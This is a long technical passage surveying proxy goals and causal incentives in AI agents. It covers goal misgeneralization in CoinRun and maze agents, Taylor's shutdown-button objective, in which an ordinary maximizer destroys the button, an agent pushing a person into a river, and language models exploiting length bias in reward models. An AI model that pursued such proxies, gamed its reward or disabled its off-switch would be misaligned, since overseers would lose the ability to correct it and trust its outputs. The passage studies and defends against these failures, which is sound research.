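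A softer rule doesn't help. Suppose training maximizes accuracy minus λ times d, where d is the difference between how often the agent goes right when the sign points right and when it points left. By the same argument as before, the best accuracy for a given d between 0 and 0.8 is 0.6 + 0.5d, so training maximizes

0.6 + (0.5 − λ)d.

If λ is below 0.5, the best choice is the seeker, with d = 0.8, so the penalty changes nothing. If λ is above 0.5, the best choice is d = 0, and training produces an agent that walks away from visible targets. Hiding the sign from the agent gives a worse result under a heavy penalty. The best accuracy with the sign hidden is 0.5 + 0.625d, so once λ exceeds 0.625 the agent does best by ignoring the target as well.

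### Comparing only cases with the same G

An obvious repair is to require that the agent's choice be independent of P given G. Since G and P are the only inputs here, this means that for each position of the target, the choice has the same distribution whichever way the sign points. The seeker passes this test, but the sign-follower and the agent in the table both fail it.

The repaired requirement has to replace the original one because, as the previous section showed, an agent that meets both can only guess. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a general version of this result for features used in prediction.

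Independence given G also requires an accurate record of G. Suppose the auditor's log gives the wrong location for the target in 5% of runs, at random. She selects the runs in which the log says "right" and looks at what the seeker did:

- Where the sign also pointed right, the target really was on the right in 0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99% of runs.
- Where the sign pointed left, it was on the right in 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68% of runs.

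The seeker always goes to the true location, so in the log it goes right 99% of the time with one sign and 68% with the other. A small error in the record has made a perfect policy look heavily dependent on the sign. (If the agent itself sees the target unclearly, it has a good reason to use the sign, which is a separate problem for the next section.)

The auditor also has to know how the link between P and G arose. Suppose the driver brakes for 95% of pedestrians, and braking turns on the dashboard light. Among cases with a pedestrian, the light is on exactly when she brakes, so her braking and the light are completely dependent given G, even though she ignores the light. Recording the light just before each decision doesn't fully solve this, because if she was already braking, the light is already on and she will probably keep braking. The auditor must also compare cases with the same earlier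 action.

Selection can cause a similar problem. If the technician deletes recordings in which the agent and the sign disagree, every remaining run shows the agent following the sign, including the runs in which it simply made a mistake. For a policy that acts on G alone, the results are:

| Source of the link | Does setting P change the action? | Is A independent of P given G? |
|---|---|---|
| P and G share a cause | no | yes |
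| G causes P | no | yes |
| The action causes P | no | only if G fully determines the action |
| Selection on P and G | no | yes |
| Selection on P and the action | no | only if G fully determines the action |

If the policy has other legitimate inputs linked to P, the auditor needs to hold those fixed too. Otherwise, an agent that avoids wet floors, for example, would seem to respond to a sign that cleaners tend to turn when they mop.

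Finally, P has to vary among cases with the same G. A sign that is correct 90% of the time gives the auditor about ten useful runs in a hundred. If the sign is always correct, she has none, and the seeker and the follower both pass.

### Environments that hide a proxy-seeker

If the sign is perfect, training also can't use reward to select between the seeker and the follower, because both earn the same reward in every run. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this situation in general terms. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal would do badly under some other condition, and that training may produce any capable agent that is optimal for the intended goal under the training conditions. Then training may produce a capable agent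 that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this can happen, so finding out how often it does requires experiments.

In the best-known experiments, by Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The agents saw only the screen pixels and received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. To interpret the failures, the team estimated how often an agent would pick up the coin by accident if it were invisible. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end picked it up more often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them.

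To test whether the agents were heading for the right-hand wall or just moving right, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. These agents also have a critic, which estimates the reward to expect from the current position and guides the training of the policy. In 950 images from different parts of the levels, the critic's estimate was highest near the end, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different proxies from the same training.

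In another experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner in new mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The team then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Less variety was needed in CoinRun, where Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

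A proxy can also be a colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained the same result in a simpler five-by-five maze without dead ends. Even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects in these mazes before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

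Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, 12 of them on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent: a model that gave each object a single score, when fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

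Shape tended to matter more than colour in these experiments, the reverse of the earlier result with the gem and the line. The objects and mazes were different, so neither result establishes a general rule. Brown and Young also found that agents trained on a second goal kept some attraction to features of their first, even when the second goal lacked those features. An auditor who knows only the last stage of training may therefore look for the wrong proxy.

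Reading the policy sometimes reveals a proxy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and lava elsewhere confirmed this.

The agent got stuck in those tests, which Langosco and colleagues would probably class as a loss of capability rather than pursuit of the wrong goal. They separate the two by asking whether the policy behaves more like an agent with a goal or a mechanism without one. In a small grid world, they estimated the probability of having a goal at above 99.9% for a policy that walked to the target's old position, and at about 7% for one that got stuck when its own starting point moved.

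### How rare the telling cases can be

When some training situations separate the proxy from the goal, their number matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this for environments made up of many levels, such as different mazes. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. A maze with the cheese in the corner does not distinguish "go to the corner" from "go to the cheese". Neither does a maze with the cheese walled off, since no policy can earn any true reward there.

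Under their first theorem, ordinary training may produce a proxy-seeker if distinguishing levels are rare enough. If a share β of the levels in deployment are C-distinguishing, that policy can fall short by more than βC in deployment.

Their second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible reward there and what the policy earns. Suppose an adversary chooses the levels with the greatest regret for the current policy, and training minimizes that regret. Any policy within ε of the minimum is then within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets. The proof is short:

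1. The policy's regret in deployment is at most its regret on the levels that the adversary would choose.
2. That is at most ε above the lowest value that any policy could achieve.
3. The lowest value is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could act optimally in every one.

In the door example, the follower's average regret is 0.1 in ordinary runs. An adversary would choose only the runs in which the sign is wrong, where the follower's regret is 1. This amounts to turning the sign and training the policy on the result, so the method applies the interventional test during training.

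The team tested both objectives in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution. It produced proxy-seekers until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes, or about 1% in the dish mazes. Langosco and colleagues had needed 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold varies a good deal between environments.

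Methods based on regret still worked when distinguishing levels were rarer. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of those levels. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

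In practice nobody has exact values, and the team could compute them only because the mazes were simple. A practical substitute is to treat the highest reward the agent has earned so far in a level as the highest possible. This fails when the agent has never done well in that level. With keys and chests, this error made ACCEL perform worse than domain randomization. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one attempt to estimate regret more accurately.

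The adversary has to look for levels with high regret, not just low reward. When it looked for low reward, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored corner mazes, for most shares of distinguishing levels. The agents learned little from these mazes and performed poorly even in ordinary ones.

Training for longer only partly made up for using a weaker method. With the dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped producing proxy-seekers as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, domain randomization did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

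The results also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. The team had given the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, all the methods became fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore depend on how the agent sees the maze as well as on how often the proxy and the goal diverge.

An adversary can't choose levels it can't reach. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels. If the designers considered only ordinary mazes when they wrote the reward, an adversary that seeks out unusual ones will train the agent on cases they never checked.

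## Proxies as evidence and proxies as goals

So far the agent at the doors has seen the target clearly, so it had no need of the sign. Suppose now that fog covers the glass. The agent has a sensor that shows the correct door 80% of the time. The sign is still correct 90% of the time, and the two err independently. If they agree, the agent should go where both point. They disagree in 26% of runs:

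- in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of runs, the sign is right and the sensor is wrong;
- in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of runs, the sensor is right and the sign is wrong.

When the sign and the sensor disagree, the sign is right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time. The best policy is therefore to go where the sign points in every run. This policy reaches the target in 90% of runs, compared with 80% for an agent that uses only the sensor.

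This policy is A := P, the same rule the sign-follower uses. Setting the sign by hand determines the policy's choice, so the policy fails the tests for direct and total effects by the widest possible margin. Yet a designer who cared only about reaching the target would choose it.

### Is it a fault to use the sign?

The failed test does expose a weakness, because anyone who controls the sign can control the agent's choice. If a prankster sets the sign without knowing where the target is, the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, below the 80% it would achieve using only its own sensor. If the prankster knows the location and always points the sign the wrong way, the rate falls to zero. A designer who expects tampering may prefer to hide the sign and accept 80%, but this has no benefit if the designer expects the signs to stay as they are.

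But the test doesn't show what the agent values. An agent that valued standing where signs point, for its own sake, would follow the same rule, so we couldn't distinguish the two by changing only the sign. One way to distinguish them is to change the accuracy of the other evidence. If the sensor's accuracy improves to 95%, it is right in 0.095 / 0.14 = 68% of its disagreements with the sign. An agent that uses the sign as evidence will switch to the sensor once it has learned of the improvement, while an agent that values the sign's direction will keep following the sign.

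Another way is to tell the agent that somebody set the sign by hand. A sign set by hand is no evidence of the target's location, so the agent then does best to use its sensor. A mere suspicion may not justify the switch, though. If the agent thinks that somebody set the sign at random with probability s, the sign is correct with probability

0.9(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.9 − 0.4s,

which falls below the sensor's 0.8 only when s exceeds 25%. This assumes that whoever set the sign paid no attention to the target. If a helpful guide had seen the target and turned the sign towards it, the sign would be better evidence than before.

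*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes these two kinds of intervention. Agents know about a *pre-policy* intervention when they choose their policies, while a *post-policy* intervention comes too late for them to adapt. Earlier work assumed that either every agent knows about an intervention or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to agents that know about some interventions and not others. For example, an agent might learn that somebody turned the sign but not that somebody also rewired its sensor.

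In the foggy-doors example, turning the sign without telling the agent measures how vulnerable the agent is to tampering. Turning the sign and telling the agent gives evidence about what it pursues, but only if it can receive and use that information. A policy whose only inputs are the sensor and the sign cannot receive an announcement. A policy that never saw such announcements in training may ignore them, and would then fail the test regardless of what it was pursuing.

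### When every optimal policy uses the proxy

Every optimal policy uses the sign when the glass is fogged, but at least one doesn't when the glass is clear. Everitt and colleagues define the *response incentive* to capture this difference. A policy *responds* to a variable if, in at least one possible case, setting that variable to some value would change the action. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A response incentive is therefore a property of the task, meaning what the agent can observe, how the world works and what earns reward.

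The causal graph alone can often rule one out. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, state the criterion as three conditions. A graph allows a response incentive on a variable V if and only if:

1. V is an input to the policy, or a chain of arrows leads from V to an input. Call this input W.
2. A chain of arrows leads from the action to the reward.
3. W can still carry information about the reward when one already knows the action and the policy's other inputs.

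D-separation is a rule for checking the third condition. The condition holds if at least one path between W and the reward is open, meaning that nothing blocks it. A path can follow arrows in either direction. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something it influences. Any other variable in the middle of the path blocks it only if we know its value.

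The sign is an input, and the action affects the reward, so the first two conditions hold. The path P ← G → reward connects the sign to the reward through the target. In fog the agent doesn't know G, so this path is open and the graph allows a response incentive on the sign. Through clear glass the agent knows G, which blocks this path. The path through the action is also blocked, because the action is known. The sign then can't have a response incentive, whatever numbers the model uses.

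A graph can allow an incentive that a particular task does not have. The sensor meets the same three conditions as the sign, but when the sensor is 80% accurate, the optimal policy never uses it, so only the sign has a response incentive. When the sensor is 95% accurate, only the sensor has one. Everitt and colleagues prove that every graph that meets the conditions is compatible with at least one task in which the incentive exists, so no criterion based on the graph alone could be more precise.

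They then connect response incentives to fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair towards a sensitive attribute S if, among people with the same inputs and the same S, each action would have been just as likely had S been different. They prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair towards S exactly when S has a response incentive.

A single policy can respond to S without being unfair. For example, the policy S xor a coin toss responds to S in every case, but S doesn't change the probability of any action. The theorem still holds because it concerns all optimal policies. If an optimal policy tosses a coin between several actions, those actions must be equally good. A policy that always picks the same one of them is then also optimal, and it doesn't respond to S.

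In the main example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race influences which school an applicant attends, and the school influences the grade, but gender influences neither. Gender is an input, but its only path to the accuracy of the prediction runs through the prediction, which blocks that path. A predictor could still treat men and women differently, but this would not make it more accurate. Race is not an input, but the school it influences carries information about the grade, so the graph allows a response incentive on race. Removing the school from the inputs removes this incentive.

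Asking whether the predictor would benefit from knowing an applicant's race gives the wrong answer in both cases. When the school is an input, the predictor has an incentive to respond to race even though race adds no information. Race would be useful if the school were removed, but then no policy could respond to it.

The theorem describes what an objective rewards, so it constrains a trained policy only indirectly. If S has a response incentive, every counterfactually fair policy is suboptimal. More training won't fix this and may make it worse, so the designer has to change the inputs or the reward, or accept a lower score. If S has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but training may find an unfair one instead, just as it may produce the sign-follower when the sign is always correct. The criterion also doesn't measure the size of the incentive, since the graph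 is the same whether using the sign adds 10 percentage points of accuracy or 0.01.

### Proxies that the action brings about

In the other difficult case, the arrow runs from A to P, as with the earlier agent that picks the nearer door and turns the sign to match. An auditor who turns the sign afterwards can't change the choice the agent has already made. So A(p) = A(p′) in every case, and the agent passes the counterfactual invariance test even though it pursues only the proxy.

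A more useful experiment changes how actions lead to the proxy and lets the agent find out. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

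0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. So it chooses right.

The mouse may be after the cheese, or it may be after the right-hand square, where the cheese usually is. Lifting it into the left-hand square after it has moved wouldn't tell us which. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a companion, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms include the chance of sliding the wrong way and the chance that the cheese is on the right. Changing a mechanism in every run, so that the mouse can learn about the change and adapt, separates the two goals:

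| Change that the mouse learns about | Choice if it is after the cheese | Choice if it is after the right-hand square |
|---|---|---|
| None | right | right |
| The cheese is usually on the left | left | right |
| The ice usually carries it the wrong way | left | left |
| A coin toss decides whether it gets cheese, wherever it ends up | either | right |
| The coin toss and the change to the ice together | either | left |

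The last two rows distinguish ends from means. Once the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to react to the ice, so its position was only a means, whereas a mouse that wants to be on the square still reacts. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure that uses such comparisons correctly identifies an agent's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally after every change and never switches between equally good policies without a reason.

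Interventions on mechanisms correspond to pre-policy interventions, so the agent needs some way to adapt. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat, which would behave as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In the view of Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. Likewise, a training process can be an agent even when the policy it produces is not.

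An auditor can get different answers from retraining a policy and from testing the original. Suppose a mouse trained with cheese as its reward has learned to go to the right-hand square wherever the cheese is. If we move the cheese to the left and retrain the mouse, the new policy will go left. This shows that the training rewards cheese, but not what the old policy was pursuing. To find that out, we have to test the old policy where it can perceive the change, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

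### Incentives to control, and intentions

Several definitions try to say when an agent acts in order to influence P. An early one counted any variable that the agent would benefit from controlling. Carey and colleagues point out that, by this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

Everitt and colleagues' *instrumental control incentive* counts only influence the agent actually has. Let P(a) be the value the proxy would take after action a. Suppose the agent takes its optimal action, but we set the proxy to P(a) for some other action a and change only what follows from the proxy's value. If this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on P. Such an incentive is possible in a causal graph exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action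 through P to the reward. The definition therefore excludes side effects that don't affect the reward.

However, the definition doesn't distinguish the main reason for an action from a small bonus. Suppose a courier robot can deliver a parcel or stay at the depot, and delivering always earns a five-star rating. The robot's utility is 10 for the delivery itself, 1 for the rating and −5 for the fuel used, so delivering is worth 6 and staying is worth 0. There is an instrumental control incentive on the rating because the trip would be worth only 5 without it, but the robot would make the trip anyway. If the values of the delivery and the rating were swapped, the robot would deliver only to get the rating, but under the definition there would still be incentives on both the delivery and the rating.

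Definitions of intention distinguish these two robots. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose fixing some outcomes at the values the chosen action would give them, then checking whether an alternative action becomes at least as good. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would suffice, the agent intended to affect those outcomes. With the delivery guaranteed, the first robot could stay at the depot and get 10 instead of 6, so it intended the delivery. With only the rating guaranteed, staying would be worth 1, so the rating was not the reason for the trip. The results are reversed for the second robot, which intended to affect the rating rather than the delivery.

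Whether someone intended a result can depend on which alternatives one considers. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative was another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents.

Whether an agent intended an outcome can also depend on how finely the model divides up outcomes. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a loop where hitting one man stops it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intended his death. Similarly, an auditor can't ask whether an agent intended a high rating or a satisfied customer unless the model has a separate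 variable for each.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) add a second definition, for intending a particular outcome, under which the outcome must be the best one the agent considers possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a counterexample. A recommender earns reward when a user keeps watching, and the best result is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, but the recommender can't influence whether that happens. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. *The Reasons that Agents Act* instead fixes each outcome only where doing so matters to the choice. The recommender then intends the user to watch when its recommendations make the difference, and not when the user is asleep. The graphical criterion for intent is the same as for instrumental control incentives.

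This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and values, which an auditor may not know. In a behavioural version, the auditor instead guarantees the outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent acts optimally after every such guarantee and switches policies only for a strictly higher reward.

The team tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, the test classifies the model as having intended the user to get medical help.

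The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But besides guaranteeing that outcome, the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. As with the reviews of Mexican and Indian restaurants, an edit to the text can change more than the fact it was meant to change.

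### Objectives that leave out one path

A designer can also try to give the agent an objective that gives no value to influencing P. Taylor proposed one in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), building on an idea of Chris Olah's. The agent compares actions as if its choice had no influence on P. It assumes that P occurs as often as it does under the agent's actual policy, and a policy is optimal if no alternative scores better with P held fixed at that frequency.

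Taylor illustrates this with a shutdown button and four actions, where the score depends on whether anyone presses the button:

| Action | Does anyone press the button? | Score if nobody presses it | Score if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

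An ordinary maximizer destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and on that assumption making 10 paperclips would score 10. If it always makes 10 paperclips, somebody always presses the button, and on that assumption shutting down would score 10. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The agent then assumes a 50% chance of a press, so both actions appear to be worth 5, while pressing the button appears to be worth 2.5 and destroying it 4.5.

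So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but tosses a coin to decide whether to work. Its true score is also always zero, because it either shuts down when nobody has pressed the button or makes paperclips until somebody does.

In a ten-step version, a human presses the button after the eighth paperclip. The score is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps for which the agent is off if someone does. With a 50% chance of a press, a plan to make n paperclips and then stop appears to score n/2 + (10 − n)/2 = 5, whatever n is. Taylor therefore considers it optimal for the agent to make 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half, even though in the second case it carries on after the human has pressed the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this but found no stable one.

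This calculation assumes that the agent fixes n in advance. An agent that watches the button could instead work until the human presses it and then stop, for an apparent score of 10/2 + 2/2 = 6. The solution then changes. With probability 5/9, the agent works until the human stops it, and otherwise it shuts down at the start without being asked.

The rule, which is meant to stop the agent from controlling the button, can also make it ignore useful evidence about whether the button will be pressed. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss that determines whether somebody will press the button. A paperclip is worth 3 if they do, and a staple is worth 2 if they don't. The agent should make a paperclip when the coin means a press and a staple when it doesn't, which earns 2.5 on average. But if it uses the overall 50% chance of a press, it values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1 whatever the coin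 shows, so it always makes paperclips and earns only 1.5 on average.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea to many steps and describe other ways to choose the assumed value of P. In their main version, the designer chooses a default action ā, and the agent maximizes

U(a, P(ā)),

the reward it would get from action a if the proxy took the value it would have had under ā. Only effects along paths that avoid P then count, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on P. In Taylor's four-action game, this removes the coin toss but makes the default decisive. If the default is to shut down, the agent assumes that nobody presses the button and makes 10 paperclips. If the default is to make 10 paperclips, it assumes that somebody does press it and shuts down at once.

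In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to where the person is, even though it doesn't act in order to move them.

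The objective is hard to compute in practice because experiments alone can't generally determine such path-specific effects beyond a single step. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how P would have developed.

Removing the incentive to influence a variable doesn't remove the influence either. In a second test, a simulated recommender chose among ten types of article for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective, set up not to exploit users' preferences, slowed the drift in those preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where P is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at P are unlikely to do harm through it. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable,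 although one harmful example can show that it isn't.

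## Which criteria suit alignment: reward models and language models

Developers usually take three steps to train a language model to give helpful answers. First, they collect pairs of answers and ask people which answer in each pair is better. Then they fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is close to σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

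People tend to prefer longer answers, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model learns to write longer answers that contain no more information. *ODIN* (2024) describes this as the most common way in which language models exploit a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks, which can raise scores too. Length is a harder case than exclamation marks, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

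### How a sound reward model correlates with length

Suppose an answer consists of facts and filler. Let G be the number of relevant facts and F the amount of filler, both in standardised units, independent and normally distributed. The length is L = G + F, and only the facts make an answer better. Compare a reward model that scores the facts alone, one that copies raters who give half credit for filler, and one that has no correlation with length:

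| Score | Correlation with length | Effect of one more unit of filler | Pairs of answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.71 | 0 | 100% |
| G + 0.5F | 0.95 | 0.5 | 85% |
| G − F | 0 | −1 | 75% |

The sound score, G, has a correlation of 0.71 with length, although nobody can raise it by padding an answer. To remove the correlation, a reward model has to deduct as much for a unit of filler as it adds for a unit of facts. It then ranks fewer pairs correctly than the model that copied the raters' bias. (It may still be safer to train on, because padding lowers its score.)

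Treating length as evidence of quality can help a reward model that can't count facts reliably, just as using the sign could help the agent at the foggy doors. This works for answers whose writers don't know about the score. It fails during training because the language model controls the length of its answers and gets rewarded for changing it.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a setting where a hidden variable raises both the quality and the length of answers, and the reward model receives only the length and a noisy measure of quality. An ordinary reward model gives length a positive weight, so padding an answer raises its reward even when the content stays the same. A regression method that first removes from the other variables the part that length predicts brings this weight close to zero. For training, then, invariance to padding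 is the criterion that matters, even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices a little less well.

### Measuring the effect of length

The obvious measure is the average score of long answers minus the average score of short ones. In the example, it would show a large effect even for the sound score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, instead estimate how the score would change if somebody changed an answer's length and nothing else:

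E[r(Y(long)) − r(Y(short))],

where Y(long) and Y(short) are two versions of the same answer. Nobody has perfect pairs of this kind, so the method uses a language model to write approximate ones:

1. Label each answer as long or short.
2. Ask the language model to make a long answer shorter, or a short answer longer, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask it to change the length of the result back.
4. Subtract the score of the short rewrite from the score of the long rewrite, ignoring the original.
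5. Average the differences over all answers.

The third step is needed, even though the original already has the right length, because the language model also changes other things, such as spelling. Comparing an original with a rewrite would mix those changes with the effect of length. Both rewrites should contain those changes, so they cancel when the two rewrites are compared.

The team tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant and the second with a vowel, but neither had typos and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows that it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the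 estimated penalty for vowels grew as the team added more typos when they used plain averages or single rewrites, but stayed near zero when they used double rewrites.

The next experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The plain average closely followed the resulting correlation between length and positive sentiment. Estimates from single rewrites were near zero but drifted downwards, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero.

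On widely used reward models, plain averages gave much larger effects than double rewrites for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of plain averages. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct an earlier model's biases, including length bias. With double rewrites, its improvement on length looked smaller than with plain averages, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

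They also print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, with the scores of each answer and its two rewrites. On average, the long answers score 0.014 higher than the short ones. The difference is 0.019 between the originals and their first rewrites, and 0.002 between the two rewrites. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they show how much using the second rewrite can change the result.

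The method gives the correct average if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption may fail for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. If the long version always has more facts, the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference, and the estimate includes the extra facts' effect on the score. An auditor therefore has to check the rewrites or have somebody else check them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two language models to grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the intended feature and preserved the rest.

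An average effect of zero can also result from effects that cancel out, as in the transplant example. The team's separate estimates for originally long and originally short answers can reveal some of this cancellation.

### Correcting for length by regression

An earlier approach uses records instead of rewrites. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

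They therefore fitted a regression in which the probability of a win is

σ(model + φ · tanh(D/s) + instruction),

where D is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. The other two terms stand for the model's general ability and for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives a prediction of the win rate if the answers had been equally long. The range for the baseline model narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

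Across 38 models, the corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The benchmark could still be gamed after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths.

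Dubois and colleagues want to measure a direct effect, which is how the choice of model affects the judge's verdict when length is held fixed. This is an interventional question, but they answer it from records, so the regression has to separate length from everything correlated with it. In the example of facts and filler, regressing even the sound score on length gives a slope of 0.5. If a model's answers contain one more unit of facts than the baseline's and no more filler, a linear version of the correction would remove half of the model's lead.

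Developers could exploit the same weakness. If they truncate the answers their model does badly on, its short answers will tend to be poor, and the regression will attribute their poor quality to length. The correction will then raise the model's score. The team added a mild penalty on φ to make this harder.

### Penalties on the correlation with length

*ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality score and a length score. Their sum has to fit the raters' choices. The training loss also includes

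|corr(quality score, L)| − corr(length score, L),

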